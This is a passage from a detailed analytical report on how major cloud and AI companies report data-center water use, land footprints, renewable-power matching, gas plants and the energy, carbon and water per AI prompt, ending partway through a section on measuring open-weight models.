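Amazon prefers to report progress as WUE, the liters of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing. Its 2025 figure was 0.12, down from 0.15 the year before, and it compares this with an industry average of 0.84 that it calculated itself. According to *Amazon reports 2.5 billion gallons of datacenter water use in 2025*, a news summary by The Executive Brief, Amazon put Meta at 0.19, Microsoft at 0.27 and Google at 1.15.

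Amazon's *Water stewardship* page counts water withdrawn, while the news summary describes its rivals' figures as water consumed. If that description is right, the comparison makes Amazon look worse, because a company can't consume more water than it withdraws. Such differences are common. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper announced by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, had to sort companies by whether they count withdrawal, count consumption or don't say. Seven of the twenty largest data-center companies published no water usage effectiveness (WUE) figure. Amazon's cloud business paid for the research, though the researchers say they kept full editorial control.

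Google publishes no company-wide figure for water usage effectiveness (WUE). Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* reports Google's argument that a global average would mask how it chooses cooling methods based on local water risk. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, estimated the figure from Google's data and found that Google would rank last.

Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that the company's data centers used 42.4 TWh of electricity in 2025 with a PUE of 1.09, so about 38.9 TWh reached the computers. Dividing Google's water totals by that amount gives 1.3 liters withdrawn and 1.0 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour. The withdrawal figure is about eleven times Amazon's. Google's true figure is probably a little higher, because its electricity total includes its computers in shared buildings and its water total does not.

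Google is right that an average can hide local differences. If Microsoft opened a second set of data centers just like Dublin's, the average withdrawal at its listed sites would fall from 0.30 to 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, but water use in Phoenix would not change. Yet Google publishes a worldwide average for PUE, where it does very well, and that average hides local differences too. A WUE for each site would meet Google's objection, and Google could produce one by adding each site's electricity use to the table it already publishes.

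Amazon does not disclose its total electricity use, but its WUE allows a second estimate. Withdrawing 9.5 billion liters at 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour implies about 79 TWh for computing, or 90 TWh including cooling and other overhead. The estimate based on Amazon's emissions was lower, at 63 to 67 TWh. Amazon's grids may be cleaner than its rivals', which would make the emissions-based estimate too low. It is also possible that 90 TWh is too high, because the WUE may cover fewer buildings than the water total.

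### Water used at the power plant

Fossil fuel and nuclear power plants need a lot of water, but Meta is the only one of the four companies that publishes its indirect water use, meaning the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures, which cover 2024, that its indirect use was roughly 24 times the amount used at its data centers. In 2025, the indirect figure rose 37% while on-site consumption fell, so the ratio would be about 34 if Meta used the same method in both years.

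De Vries-Gao told Axios that nobody knows whether Meta's ratio of indirect to on-site water use is typical, and it probably isn't typical of Google. A company's ratio can be high because the power plants that supply it use a lot of water or because its data centers use very little, as Meta's do. The UN University study implies that American grids use at most about 5.7 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. If Google and Microsoft got all their power from those grids, Google's indirect water use would be up to 6 times its on-site consumption, and Microsoft's up to 26 times. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the ratio for all American data centers in 2023 at about 12, according to figures quoted by the blog Live in the Future.

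Like location-based emissions, Meta's figure for indirect water use ignores the company's clean-energy purchases. Counting them would lower the figure, because wind and solar farms need little water, but would make it less useful for judging the effect on rivers near Meta's data centers. In Louisiana, for example, Harder reports that the utility Entergy wants to build seven gas-fired units to serve Meta.

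Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research nonprofit, told Axios that it was "probably not totally fair" to hold a company responsible for water that someone else's power plant uses. The utility chooses the plant and its cooling system, and a data center is one customer among many. But Gleick also called the question of responsibility legitimate, and thought that asking it would speed up a move to renewable sources that use little water. Carbon accounting offers a precedent for reporting this water. Under Scope 2, companies already report the emissions from electricity they buy, and doing so doesn't imply that they run the power plants.

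In Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, about a study by the sustainability nonprofit Ceres, James argued that data-center companies and power producers share responsibility, and called for better disclosure from both. The study estimated water use state by state, but the power that reaches a data center may come from plants in several states. A company can therefore estimate its total indirect water use fairly well and still not know where the water came from.

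### Cooling with water or with electricity

Cooling a data center without water can increase its indirect water use, the water used to generate its electricity, because fans and chillers generally need more electricity than evaporative cooling. Google says water cooling can cut a data center's energy use by about 10% in some regions, according to WaterWorld's *Google expands water stewardship efforts as data center growth increases pressure*.

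The imaginary data center from earlier uses 12 million kWh a year and consumes 6 million liters of water on site. If it gave up water cooling and lost its 10% energy saving, it would need about 1.3 million kWh more. On an American grid, generating that power could consume up to 7.6 million liters, more than the site had saved, and would add about 530 tons of CO₂e at the grid average used before. The switch might still be right if the data center is in a desert and the power plant is beside a large river. But the owner's WUE would fall to nearly zero, and a reader who saw only that figure would miss the water consumed to generate the extra power.

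Amazon's results suggest that the tradeoff can be much better than this. Amazon cools its data centers with outside air and adds water only when the temperature passes about 85°F (29°C), according to Water Technology's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*. It also lets its servers run hotter. When it compared two identical data centers on one campus, the hotter one used about half as much water. Amazon's wider analysis showed no rise in equipment failures. In Northern Virginia, its largest region, water use fell 42% in a year.

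Amazon's PUE is 1.14 and Google's is 1.09, so Amazon uses about 5% more energy for the same amount of computing. On an American grid, generating that extra energy would consume up to 0.3 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, but Amazon consumes at least 0.9 liters less than Google on site. Differences in climate and equipment may explain part of the gap, but Google's low PUE doesn't by itself justify its water use.

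Annual totals don't show that Amazon's method concentrates water use in the hottest hours of the year, when a town's other customers are also likely to want the most water.

Latitude Media reports that the newest AI chips give off so much heat in so little space that traditional air cooling often can't keep up, so companies are turning to sealed pipes that carry liquid directly to the chip. These systems use less water than evaporative cooling but more than traditional air cooling.

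### Replenishment

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* says that the company replenished 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2025, equal to 78% of its freshwater consumption. Replenishment means paying for projects that return water to a river basin or improve its condition, such as refilling an aquifer, restoring a wetland or helping other users waste less. Google had 165 of these projects in 97 watersheds.

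These projects don't reduce the water a data center draws, which at Council Bluffs was 1.7 billion gallons in 2025. A project upstream in the same basin may leave more water for the town, but one in another state will not. Google aims by 2030 to replenish more freshwater than it consumes "on average" across its offices and data centers (Google, 2026), so a surplus in one basin can make up for a shortfall in another.

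The percentage also depends on which total Google divides by. The 7.7 billion gallons equal 71% of all the water Google consumed, including recycled water, and 52% of what it withdrew. Google has still made progress by its own measure, since the gap between the freshwater it consumed and the water it replenished shrank from about 2.7 billion gallons in 2024 to 2.2 billion in 2025, even as consumption rose by more than a third.

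Meta ties its target more closely to local conditions. It aims to restore twice the water it consumes in highly stressed regions and an equal amount in moderately stressed ones, according to its *Connecting to a better reality*. It supports projects in the watersheds where it owns data centers or offices, and an outside firm, LimnoTech, calculates the volumes, according to *Our approach to water restoration*.

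Microsoft's site table, which lists replenishment beside withdrawal, shows most clearly that a company can replenish more water than it withdraws overall and still fall short at some sites. Across the 29 locations, Microsoft replenished 6.2 billion liters and withdrew 4.7 billion, but all of the replenishment took place at seven of them. Querétaro in Mexico received 59 times what Microsoft's data centers there withdrew, Phoenix nearly three times, and Quincy about two-thirds. In Boydton, Virginia, where Microsoft uses more electricity than at any other listed location, it withdrew 362 million liters and had not yet replenished any.

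## What do the cloud companies report about land and renewable power?

The cloud companies report less about land than about the other two footprints Guterres named. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta don't appear to publish how much land their data centers occupy, or how much is used by the power plants, mines and factories that supply them. They publish far more about renewable power, but "100% renewable" in a company report rarely means that renewable sources supplied the data centers at every hour.

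### How the UN University calculates a land footprint

Aczel and colleagues give each kilowatt-hour a land footprint that covers energy infrastructure such as power plants, dam reservoirs, and fuel extraction sites. Their estimate of 6,900 square kilometers for 2025 therefore excludes the land occupied by the data centers themselves.

That omission probably makes little difference to the total. At the study's world average, the 12 million kWh that the imaginary data center uses in a year have a land footprint of about 18 hectares, or 25 football fields. The data center's average demand is only 1.4 megawatts, so its equipment would probably fit in a building the size of a supermarket. But the neighbors Guterres had in mind live beside that building, while the power plants and mines may be hundreds of kilometers away, so the UN method can't be used to work out how much local land a data center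 will take.

Switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon but uses far more land, presumably because growing fuel needs more space than mining it. Grids with a lot of hydropower or onshore wind also tend to have large land footprints.

Sweden's electricity, for example, has a carbon footprint about 90% below the world average but a land footprint two to four times the average. American electricity has a carbon footprint only 18% below average, but its land footprint is a fraction of the average. Based on these figures, moving a data center from Virginia to Sweden would cut the carbon footprint of its power by at least 85% but multiply the land footprint several times.

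Area is a crude measure of harm, though. A reservoir floods a valley, while farmers can usually keep growing crops between wind turbines. Land figures would be more useful if they separated land that a project takes over completely from land that other people can still use.

### What the companies publish about land

In the "Land protection" table of its fact sheet, Microsoft reports that it had paid to protect 16,266 acres (66 square kilometers) by June 2025. Three-quarters of this land is forest in Belize, and the rest is in the United States. Conservation groups and public agencies own the land or hold legal rights that restrict its use. The protected area has grown by 3% since fiscal 2023, while Microsoft's electricity use has grown by 57%.

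The fact sheet has no matching table for the land Microsoft occupies, so readers can't compare the land it protects with the land it uses. At the UN study's world average, the electricity Microsoft used in fiscal 2025 would have a land footprint of about 570 square kilometers, nearly nine times the protected area. The true figure may be much lower because a large part of Microsoft's electricity comes from American grids, but even a small fraction of that area would be a significant omission.

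The goals in the biodiversity section of Amazon's report concern how the company sources commodities. The report also describes an AI tool that rates the wildlife value of possible building sites in the United Kingdom. The tool may help Amazon avoid the worst places to build, but it doesn't show how much land Amazon builds on. The highlights Google chose from its 2026 report cover energy, emissions, waste, water and flood forecasting, but not land area.

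The companies could fill part of this gap without much work. Each company knows the area of the sites it owns, and could ask the developers of the wind and solar farms it buys power from for the area of those. The land under mines and chip factories would be much harder to work out, because a cloud company may be several suppliers away from them.

Land also limits how much clean power a company can buy. In Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, where Google has data centers, scarce land severely restricts wind and solar farms, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Only 13% of the electricity used by Google's Asia-Pacific data centers in 2025 was carbon-free.

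### Renewable power, carbon-free power and matching

Guterres asked for renewable power, and United Nations University gave wind and solar as examples in its account of the speech. Companies increasingly talk about carbon-free power, which includes nuclear as well as renewable sources such as wind, solar, hydropower and geothermal.

Google's new nuclear contracts will make only a modest difference by 2030. It has agreed to buy 615 megawatts from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due to restart in 2029. That would supply at most 5.4 TWh a year, about an eighth of what Google used in 2025. Google's deal with the reactor developer Kairos Power covers plants due between 2030 and 2035, and its fusion contract covers a plant planned for the early 2030s. Existing nuclear plants on local grids matter more for now, because their output already counts as carbon-free.

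The timing of the power matters more than the nuclear question. Suppose the imaginary data center uses electricity at a constant rate, about 33,000 kWh a day, and its owner buys all 12 million kWh that a solar farm on the same grid generates each year. The table shows an average day with 12 hours of sun, on a grid where gas plants meet the remaining demand at night.

| Kilowatt-hours | Data center uses | Solar farm generates | Solar power used at the data center | Gas power used at the data center |
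|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 16,500 | 33,000 | 16,500 | 0 |
| Night | 16,500 | 0 | 0 | 16,500 |
| Whole day | 33,000 | 33,000 | 16,500 | 16,500 |

Over the year, the solar farm generates as much power as the data center uses, so the owner can report a 100% match, but the hourly match is only 50%. The data center runs on about 6 million kWh of gas power a year. At 400 grams per kWh, this causes 2,400 tons of emissions, although the data center's market-based emissions are still zero.

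There is a reasonable argument for annual matching. The solar farm's daytime surplus goes to other customers, and if it lets a gas plant elsewhere run less, it could avoid as much carbon as the data center causes at night. The argument weakens as a grid adds solar power, because extra solar power at noon then replaces other solar power instead of gas. It fails if the solar farm is on a distant grid that already has plenty of clean power.

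Hourly matching on the same grid would require the owner to cover its nighttime use as well. The owner could store at least 16,500 kWh of solar energy in batteries each day, or buy from sources that run after dark, such as geothermal, hydroelectric or nuclear plants. This creates a tension in Guterres's request, because excluding nuclear power makes it harder for a company to run on clean power at every hour.

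Before the speech, Amazon had matched its yearly electricity use with renewable energy for three years, and Google for nine. If Guterres meant annual matching, both companies were already doing what he asked of them by 2030, although they would have to keep buying renewable energy as their demand grows. They would have to change much more if he meant renewable power at every data center, hour by hour.

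Accounting rules may move toward the stricter meaning. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is considering hourly matching for market-based emissions, and the hourly certificates that Google has begun buying fit the proposal. But Brandt told Trellis that these certificates are new and their market will take time to grow.

### What each company has promised

The companies' targets differ so much that their results aren't comparable.

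| Company | Target or claim | Can nuclear power count? | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Carbon-free power every hour, in every region, by 2030 | Yes | 65% at its data centers in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 100% "direct renewable electricity" by 2025 | No | 100% in July 2024–June 2025 |
| Amazon | 65% less carbon per unit of electricity by 2030 than in 2019 | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Renewable energy equal to its yearly electricity use | No | Matched since 2020 |

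Google has the strictest goal. Set in 2020, it calls for carbon-free power every hour of every day in every region where Google operates, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. For 2025, Google reported matching 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable power, but a carbon-free share of 65% at its data centers. The other 35% is about 15 TWh.

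Location explains part of the difference between those two percentages. In a worldwide total, extra wind power bought in the United States can make up for a shortage in Asia, but it can't supply a data center in Singapore. The carbon-free share therefore varies widely from place to place. At Google's site in Mesa, Arizona, it was 86%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

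Google calls its round-the-clock goal and its net-zero goal "moonshots". Brandt wrote in June 2026 that they had been "intentionally aspirational" from the start and that reaching them "is getting harder" because of long waits to connect new projects to the grid, supply chain delays and regulatory bottlenecks. Google has not dropped the round-the-clock goal, but an aspiration is weaker than the commitment Guterres asked for. Still, the 65% figure is more informative about the power Google's data centers run on than its 100% match is.

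Google is also asking its highest-impact suppliers to match the electricity they use to make Google products with clean power by the end of 2029. This goes beyond Guterres's request, which covered only data centers.

#### Microsoft's two percentages

Microsoft reports in its fact sheet that 100% of its electricity in fiscal 2025 was "direct renewable electricity", up from 78% the year before. It also reports matching 34.5 of the 37.0 TWh it used (93%) with renewable electricity.

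The percentages differ because Microsoft counts more sources of power in the first one. The 34.5 TWh covers power generated on its own sites, power purchase agreements (long-term contracts with a generator, such as a wind farm) and similar purchases. For "direct renewable electricity", Microsoft also counts the renewable part of the grid mix. If a third of a local grid's power comes from dams and wind farms, some of that counts toward Microsoft's total even though Microsoft did nothing to add it to the grid.

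Microsoft doesn't show how it gets from 93% to 100%. Its contracts left 2.5 TWh unmatched, and the grid mix could cover all of that only if the grids involved were entirely renewable, which is very unlikely. Microsoft probably also counts the renewable part of the grid mix for electricity that its contracts already cover. It may instead count some contracts left out of the 34.5 TWh, a figure that excludes renewable power Microsoft buys to reduce its Scope 3 emissions.

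Microsoft's emissions suggest that even the 93% figure is too high. If 2.5 TWh of electricity had produced all 2.71 million tons of its market-based Scope 2 emissions, that electricity would have emitted nearly 1,100 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than most coal plants do. At the world average of 420 grams, those emissions would correspond to about 6.4 TWh. Some of the 34.5 TWh therefore probably counts toward Microsoft's renewable targets without lowering its reported emissions, perhaps because it was generated in a different market from the one where Microsoft used power.

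One clear advantage of the new measure is that it excludes the short-term certificates Microsoft gave up in 2025. In fiscal 2024, Microsoft matched every megawatt-hour it used with renewable power, but its direct renewable share was only 78%, even counting the grid mix. At least 22% of that year's match, or about 6.6 TWh, must have depended on short-term certificates.

Microsoft plans to cut its Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions to near zero by 2030. Annual contracts for renewable power can reduce market-based emissions even if the power isn't generated at the hours when the data centers use electricity, so Microsoft could meet this goal while some of its data centers run on gas at night.

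#### Amazon's new target

On November 17, 2026, Amazon set a target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per megawatt-hour used) by 65% between 2019 and 2030. It based the target on the International Energy Agency's path to net zero by 2050, according to *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* (Hurst, 2026). *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports that Amazon cited the target when asked about the AI pledge at COP31.

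This target doesn't require Amazon to use any particular amount of renewable power, and it allows total emissions to rise. If Amazon's electricity use grows to more than 2.9 times its 2019 level, its total emissions will exceed those of 2019 even after a 65% cut in intensity. Google's electricity use had reached 3.5 times its 2019 level by 2025. With the same growth, Amazon could meet its target and still emit over 20% more from electricity than in 2019.

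*Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate plans. Day also said that Amazon had used its influence to argue for looser emissions accounting rules. Chris Roe, Amazon's director of worldwide carbon, defended carbon intensity as a sign of whether the electricity itself is getting cleaner. Roe has a point, since a company's total emissions can fall because its business shrinks. But Amazon's business is growing quickly, and its effect on the climate depends on its total emissions.

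Amazon published its method for the target but not its 2019 starting point, so readers can't tell how much work remains. Joshi (2026) argues in *How Amazon’s new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy* that Amazon seems to have reached the target five years ago.

Amazon may already have met it, judging by published figures. Clancy reports that Amazon's Scope 2 emissions per dollar of revenue fell 32% between 2019 and 2025, despite a 34% rise in the last year. But Amazon reports 34% as the rise in its total emissions from purchased electricity, and its revenue grew 12% that year, so emissions per dollar must have risen by only about 20%. The 32% fall probably also describes total emissions.

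If it does, Amazon needed only to double its electricity use after 2019 for its carbon intensity to fall by about 65%. Google's use more than tripled over those years, and so did Microsoft's between fiscal 2020 and 2025, so Amazon's very likely at least doubled. This assumes that Amazon will use market-based emissions, as it does in its main totals. A target for location-based emissions would be far harder to reach, because Amazon couldn't meet it through contracts alone.

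The new measure could also let readers calculate Amazon's undisclosed electricity total. Roe told Clancy that Amazon will report the measure every year alongside total emissions, although the company is still deciding on the details. If Amazon publishes the intensity in grams per kilowatt-hour, anyone can divide the matching emissions total by it to get the electricity use, but a percentage change from an unknown starting point wouldn't be enough.

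#### Meta's annual match

Meta bases its net-zero claim on annual matching, which doesn't show whether clean power was available during the hours and on the grids where Meta needed it. According to Harder's article on Meta's latest figures, the company was rethinking its climate goal in November 2026 as AI pushed up its emissions.

### Gas plants built for data centers

None of the four companies appears to publish a list of the gas plants built or planned for its data centers. Clancy reports that some new data centers will need gas turbines, and Brandt told Trellis that Google hadn't ruled out gas for new data centers in the short term.

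Details of particular plants have come from other sources. In January 2026, the developer Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 933-megawatt gas plant at its Goodnight data-center campus in Armstrong County, Texas, according to Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture*. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, learned about the plant from documents it obtained. Google confirmed to Cleanview that it was working with Crusoe on the campus.

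If the plant ran at full output all year and emitted 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would produce about 3.3 million tons, more than Google's operational emissions of 2.9 million tons for all of 2025. Its actual emissions would depend on how many hours it ran and how efficient its turbines were, and a permit application doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it.

Who runs the plant determines where those emissions would appear in a company's accounts. If Google ran it, they would count as Scope 1, and energy certificates couldn't reduce the figure. If Crusoe ran it and sold Google the power, they would normally fall under Scope 2. Google might be able to offset them in its market-based figure with renewable power bought elsewhere on the Texas grid. Readers couldn't identify the plant from the location-based figure either, since companies calculate it from grid averages.

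Google may soon run more power plants itself. In 2026 it bought Intersect Power's data-center and energy development business, which lets it build data centers with their own power supply, according to S&P Global. If any of those plants burn gas, Google's Scope 1 emissions, now only about 90,000 tons, could rise steeply.

Microsoft burned natural gas containing 73,445 megawatt-hours of energy in fiscal 2025, according to its fact sheet. That is a third of what it burned five years earlier and equal to 0.2% of its electricity use. The figure covers only fuel burned at sites Microsoft controls, so it leaves out gas burned by utilities and other companies to supply its data centers. The decline therefore doesn't show that Microsoft depends less on gas than it used to.

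Joshi argues that Amazon's new target is easy and leaves room for a surge of new gas plants. The arithmetic partly supports this, because if Amazon's carbon intensity is already more than 65% below its 2019 level, the company could use somewhat dirtier power and still meet its 2030 target. But that doesn't show that Amazon chose the target to make room for gas.

Meta's reported fuel use would not include gas burned in the units that Entergy plans for it in Louisiana, because Entergy, a utility, would own them. Meta could still report matching 100% of its electricity use with renewable power if it bought enough solar or wind power over the year.

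Older plants are even harder to connect to a particular company. Aczel and colleagues report that the owners of Virginia's coal-fired Clover Power Station have postponed its closure until 2045 as demand from data centers grows. Many customers share the grid it supplies, so no cloud company would list the plant as its own.

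## How much energy does one AI query use, according to the companies?

Google says a typical text request to Gemini, its AI assistant, uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy. OpenAI says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. These amounts would run a 10-watt bulb for about one and a half to two minutes. The figures cover AI alone, unlike the electricity totals in sustainability reports. But both date from mid-2025, and only Google explained how it calculated its figure.

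Neither company appears to have published a newer figure in 2026. In April, *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) repeated Google's 2025 figures. Google was still using the same comparison on its sustainability website when it posted its 2026 report there.

### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

A prompt is one request that a user sends to a chatbot. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that answered real prompts in May 2025. The authors all work at Google, so they had records that outside researchers lack. They proceeded in four steps:

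1. They listed every model that helps to answer prompts in the Gemini app, including supporting models that rank answers or decide where to send a prompt.
2. They identified the machines assigned to each model and recorded the power each machine drew, how long it was assigned to the model, and how much of that time it was idle.
3. They multiplied power by time, and then by the data center's PUE to add cooling and other overhead.
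4. They divided each model's energy by the number of prompts users had sent it, over a day or longer.

For each model, then:

energy per prompt = (power × time × PUE, added up over all machines and hours) ÷ number of prompts

Each machine combines specialized AI chips with a host (an ordinary processor and memory) that keeps the chips supplied with work. Google also keeps spare machines switched on to handle surges in demand and breakdowns. These use electricity while idle, but the service would be slower or less reliable without them, so Elsworth and colleagues count their energy too.

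| Energy per median prompt (Wh) | All data centers | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Many earlier studies counted only the chips' energy use, usually on a busy test machine. To reproduce that method, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips in the tenth of Google's data centers that used the least energy per prompt, and got 0.10 Wh, the top figure in the right-hand column. The full figure is 2.4 times as high. Most of the difference comes from the hosts, idle machines and cooling, and the rest from including the less efficient data centers. A researcher who has metered only the chips on typical machines can therefore estimate the full figure by multiplying by about 1.7, if those machines resemble Google's.

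Google's estimate still leaves out the energy used outside the data center by the internet connection and the user's phone or laptop, because Google doesn't control them. It also leaves out model training, data storage, and the data center's internal network, which Elsworth and colleagues say uses negligible energy for text.

### A median of models

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and found the model that handled the middle prompt. Their "median" is that model's average, not the middle value from measuring each prompt separately.

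Suppose an assistant uses three models:

| Imaginary model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.24 |
| Large | 30% | 2.00 |

When prompts are ranked by energy use, the middle one goes to the medium model, so the median is 0.24 Wh. The mean, which is total energy divided by total prompts, is 0.73 Wh, three times as much. If the large model used 20 Wh per prompt, the mean would rise to 6.1 Wh and the median would not change.

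Elsworth and colleagues defend the median by arguing that a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, either because the prompts involve a lot of text or because they go to a model with few users. These outliers vary a good deal over time, so typical users would learn little about their own prompts from a mean. That is a reasonable defense for someone wondering about an ordinary question to Gemini. But calculating Gemini's total energy use requires multiplying the mean by the number of prompts, and they publish neither figure.

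### From energy to carbon and water

The published carbon figure is 0.03 grams of CO₂e for the median prompt. Google's data centers emitted 94 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 by the market-based method, so the prompt's 0.24 Wh accounts for 0.023 grams. Elsworth and colleagues add 0.010 grams for the prompt's share of other hardware-related emissions, including those from manufacturing. Few earlier studies of AI queries had included manufacturing.

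The choice of the market-based method affects the prompt's carbon total more than the hardware does. By the location-based method, Google's electricity emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, which would raise the total to 0.09 grams, nearly three times the published figure. Elsworth and colleagues give both rates, but every carbon result they report uses the lower, market-based one.

Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* points out that both rates are also averages for all of Google's data centers, although it credits Google with metering the energy itself. Market-based emissions vary widely by region. The 2025 figures that Ernst & Young reviewed imply about 24 grams per kilowatt-hour in North America and 420 in Asia Pacific, so the same 0.24 Wh would emit 0.006 grams in North America and 0.10 grams in Asia Pacific. By the location-based method, the two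 regions are much closer, at 0.09 and 0.12 grams.

To estimate water use, Elsworth and colleagues multiply the energy that reaches the computers, 0.22 Wh, by a WUE of 1.15 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour. The result is about 0.25 milliliters, which they publish as 0.26 milliliters, or five drops. Amazon probably took the 1.15 figure it attributes to Google from this study.

The five drops include only water used on site. At the UN University study's upper figure for American grids, 5.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating the electricity for the prompt could consume another 1.4 milliliters. That would bring the total to about a third of a teaspoon, still very little for one prompt but six times what Google reports. Elsworth and colleagues leave this water out, although they count the carbon emitted at the same power plants. Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues mention that more efficient models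 also save water at power plants, but they don't estimate how much.

The study's carbon and water values for the chips alone are less reliable than its figures for the full boundary. The results table gives 0.02 grams and 0.12 milliliters, but the text gives 0.01 grams and 0.15 milliliters. The table's carbon value also seems to be calculated from 0.17 Wh, the energy the whole machine uses in the most efficient data centers, instead of the 0.10 Wh for the chips. The full-boundary figures are consistent, and readers can reproduce them from the published rates to within rounding.

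### The 33-fold fall in one year

Google says the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, and its carbon emissions by a factor of 44. Elsworth and colleagues left out the May 2024 values, but Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues give them as 7.91 Wh of energy and 1.43 grams of emissions.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction in energy use to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier, for a combined reduction of roughly 33-fold. Carbon fell further because Google's market-based emissions per kilowatt-hour also dropped, from 135 to 94 grams. With location-based rates in both years, carbon would have fallen about 35-fold. Nearly all of the drop in carbon therefore comes from using less energy, and only a small part from Google's purchases of clean power.

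The meaning of "better models" is less clear. Elsworth and colleagues list several techniques, including designs that activate only a small part of a model for each prompt, and distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one, such as Gemini Flash. Since the median is the average for a single model, it can drop sharply when a company moves most of its users from a large model to a small one, even if neither model has become more efficient. The paper doesn't separate the effect of such a switch from improvements in each model's efficiency. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, say the quality of the answers improved over the same year, so a switch may not have given users worse answers.

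Google says 0.24 Wh is far below many public estimates, but by its own account its median prompt used 7.91 Wh in May 2024. That is more than Alex de Vries-Gao's 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a prompt to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and more than the 4 Wh or so that researchers measured in 2022 for an open model called BLOOM. These earlier figures, which critics have since treated as wild exaggerations, were plausible for their time but are now out of date. Google's 2024 figure can't prove them right, because they concerned other companies' models.

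Google's May 2025 figure may be a poor guide to late 2026. If the energy used per prompt can fall 33-fold in one year, it can also change a lot in the next eighteen months, in either direction. Vahdat and Dean warn that the figure does not indicate future performance and will change with new models and user habits.

They also say that no independent third party has verified the data. Ernst & Young reviewed Google's 2025 electricity, carbon and water totals, but not the energy per prompt.

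### Altman's figure for ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the ChatGPT figure in a blog post on June 10, 2025, about ten weeks before Google's study came out. He wrote that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 milliliters) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). The figures appear in parentheses in a post mainly about the future of AI.

Altman did not say which models the average covered, what counted as a query, or whether the figure included idle machines and cooling. The passage also has no carbon figure. Elsworth and colleagues objected that the number can't be compared with others because Altman gave no method. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a real number to set against inflated media estimates, but thought much was missing.

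How ChatGPT compares with Gemini depends on what Altman's figure includes and what he meant by "average". If he counted everything Google counts, a ChatGPT query used about 40% more energy than a Gemini prompt. If he counted only the chips, and OpenAI's other equipment uses energy in the same proportion as Google's, the full figure would be almost 0.6 Wh, well over twice Google's. If "average" means the mean, ChatGPT might be the more efficient of the two, since Google reported a median and its mean is probably higher.

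Altman's water figure, like Google's, probably covers only water used on site. Dividing his 0.32 milliliters by 0.34 Wh gives a little under 1 liter per kilowatt-hour. That is close to Google's on-site rate and far below what it would be if it included the water used by power plants on a typical American grid.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 Wh, based on assumptions about the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o model and the chips it ran on. This estimate makes Altman's figure believable for short text exchanges at the time, but it doesn't show whether his figure also covers the long tasks that some users give ChatGPT.

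Mistral, a French model developer, has also published carbon and water figures per response in a life-cycle assessment of one of its models.

### What Google left out, and why

Google's study covers text prompts in the Gemini app but leaves out images and video, which many people also use Gemini to make. According to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), Savannah Goodman, who leads Google's work on advanced energy, said there was little agreement on how to measure even text generation, and that people had most consistently asked about text. These reasons explain why Google began with text, but they explain less well why it hadn't added images or video by mid-2026, since its method relies on metering machines and would seem to work for an image model too.

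The study also excludes the AI answers that appear above many Google search results, which reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. According to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*, Google vice president Partha Ranganathan told reporters that including them would mix "apples and oranges" because people use Search very differently from the Gemini app. This is a good reason not to average the two, but Google could still publish a separate figure for each.

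Elsworth and colleagues leave measuring the energy used in training to future work. That energy is hard to divide among prompts because each prompt's share depends on how many the model will answer before Google retires it. If Gemini's energy use were split between training and everyday use in the proportions Aczel and colleagues give, training would add between a tenth and a quarter to the energy of the average prompt.

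### Long reasoning and agents

Outside researchers can measure the energy use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not of Gemini or ChatGPT. Their results depend heavily on how they run the models. Elsworth and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The estimates were about 0.28 Wh per prompt with one method and about 1.7 Wh, six times as much, with the other.

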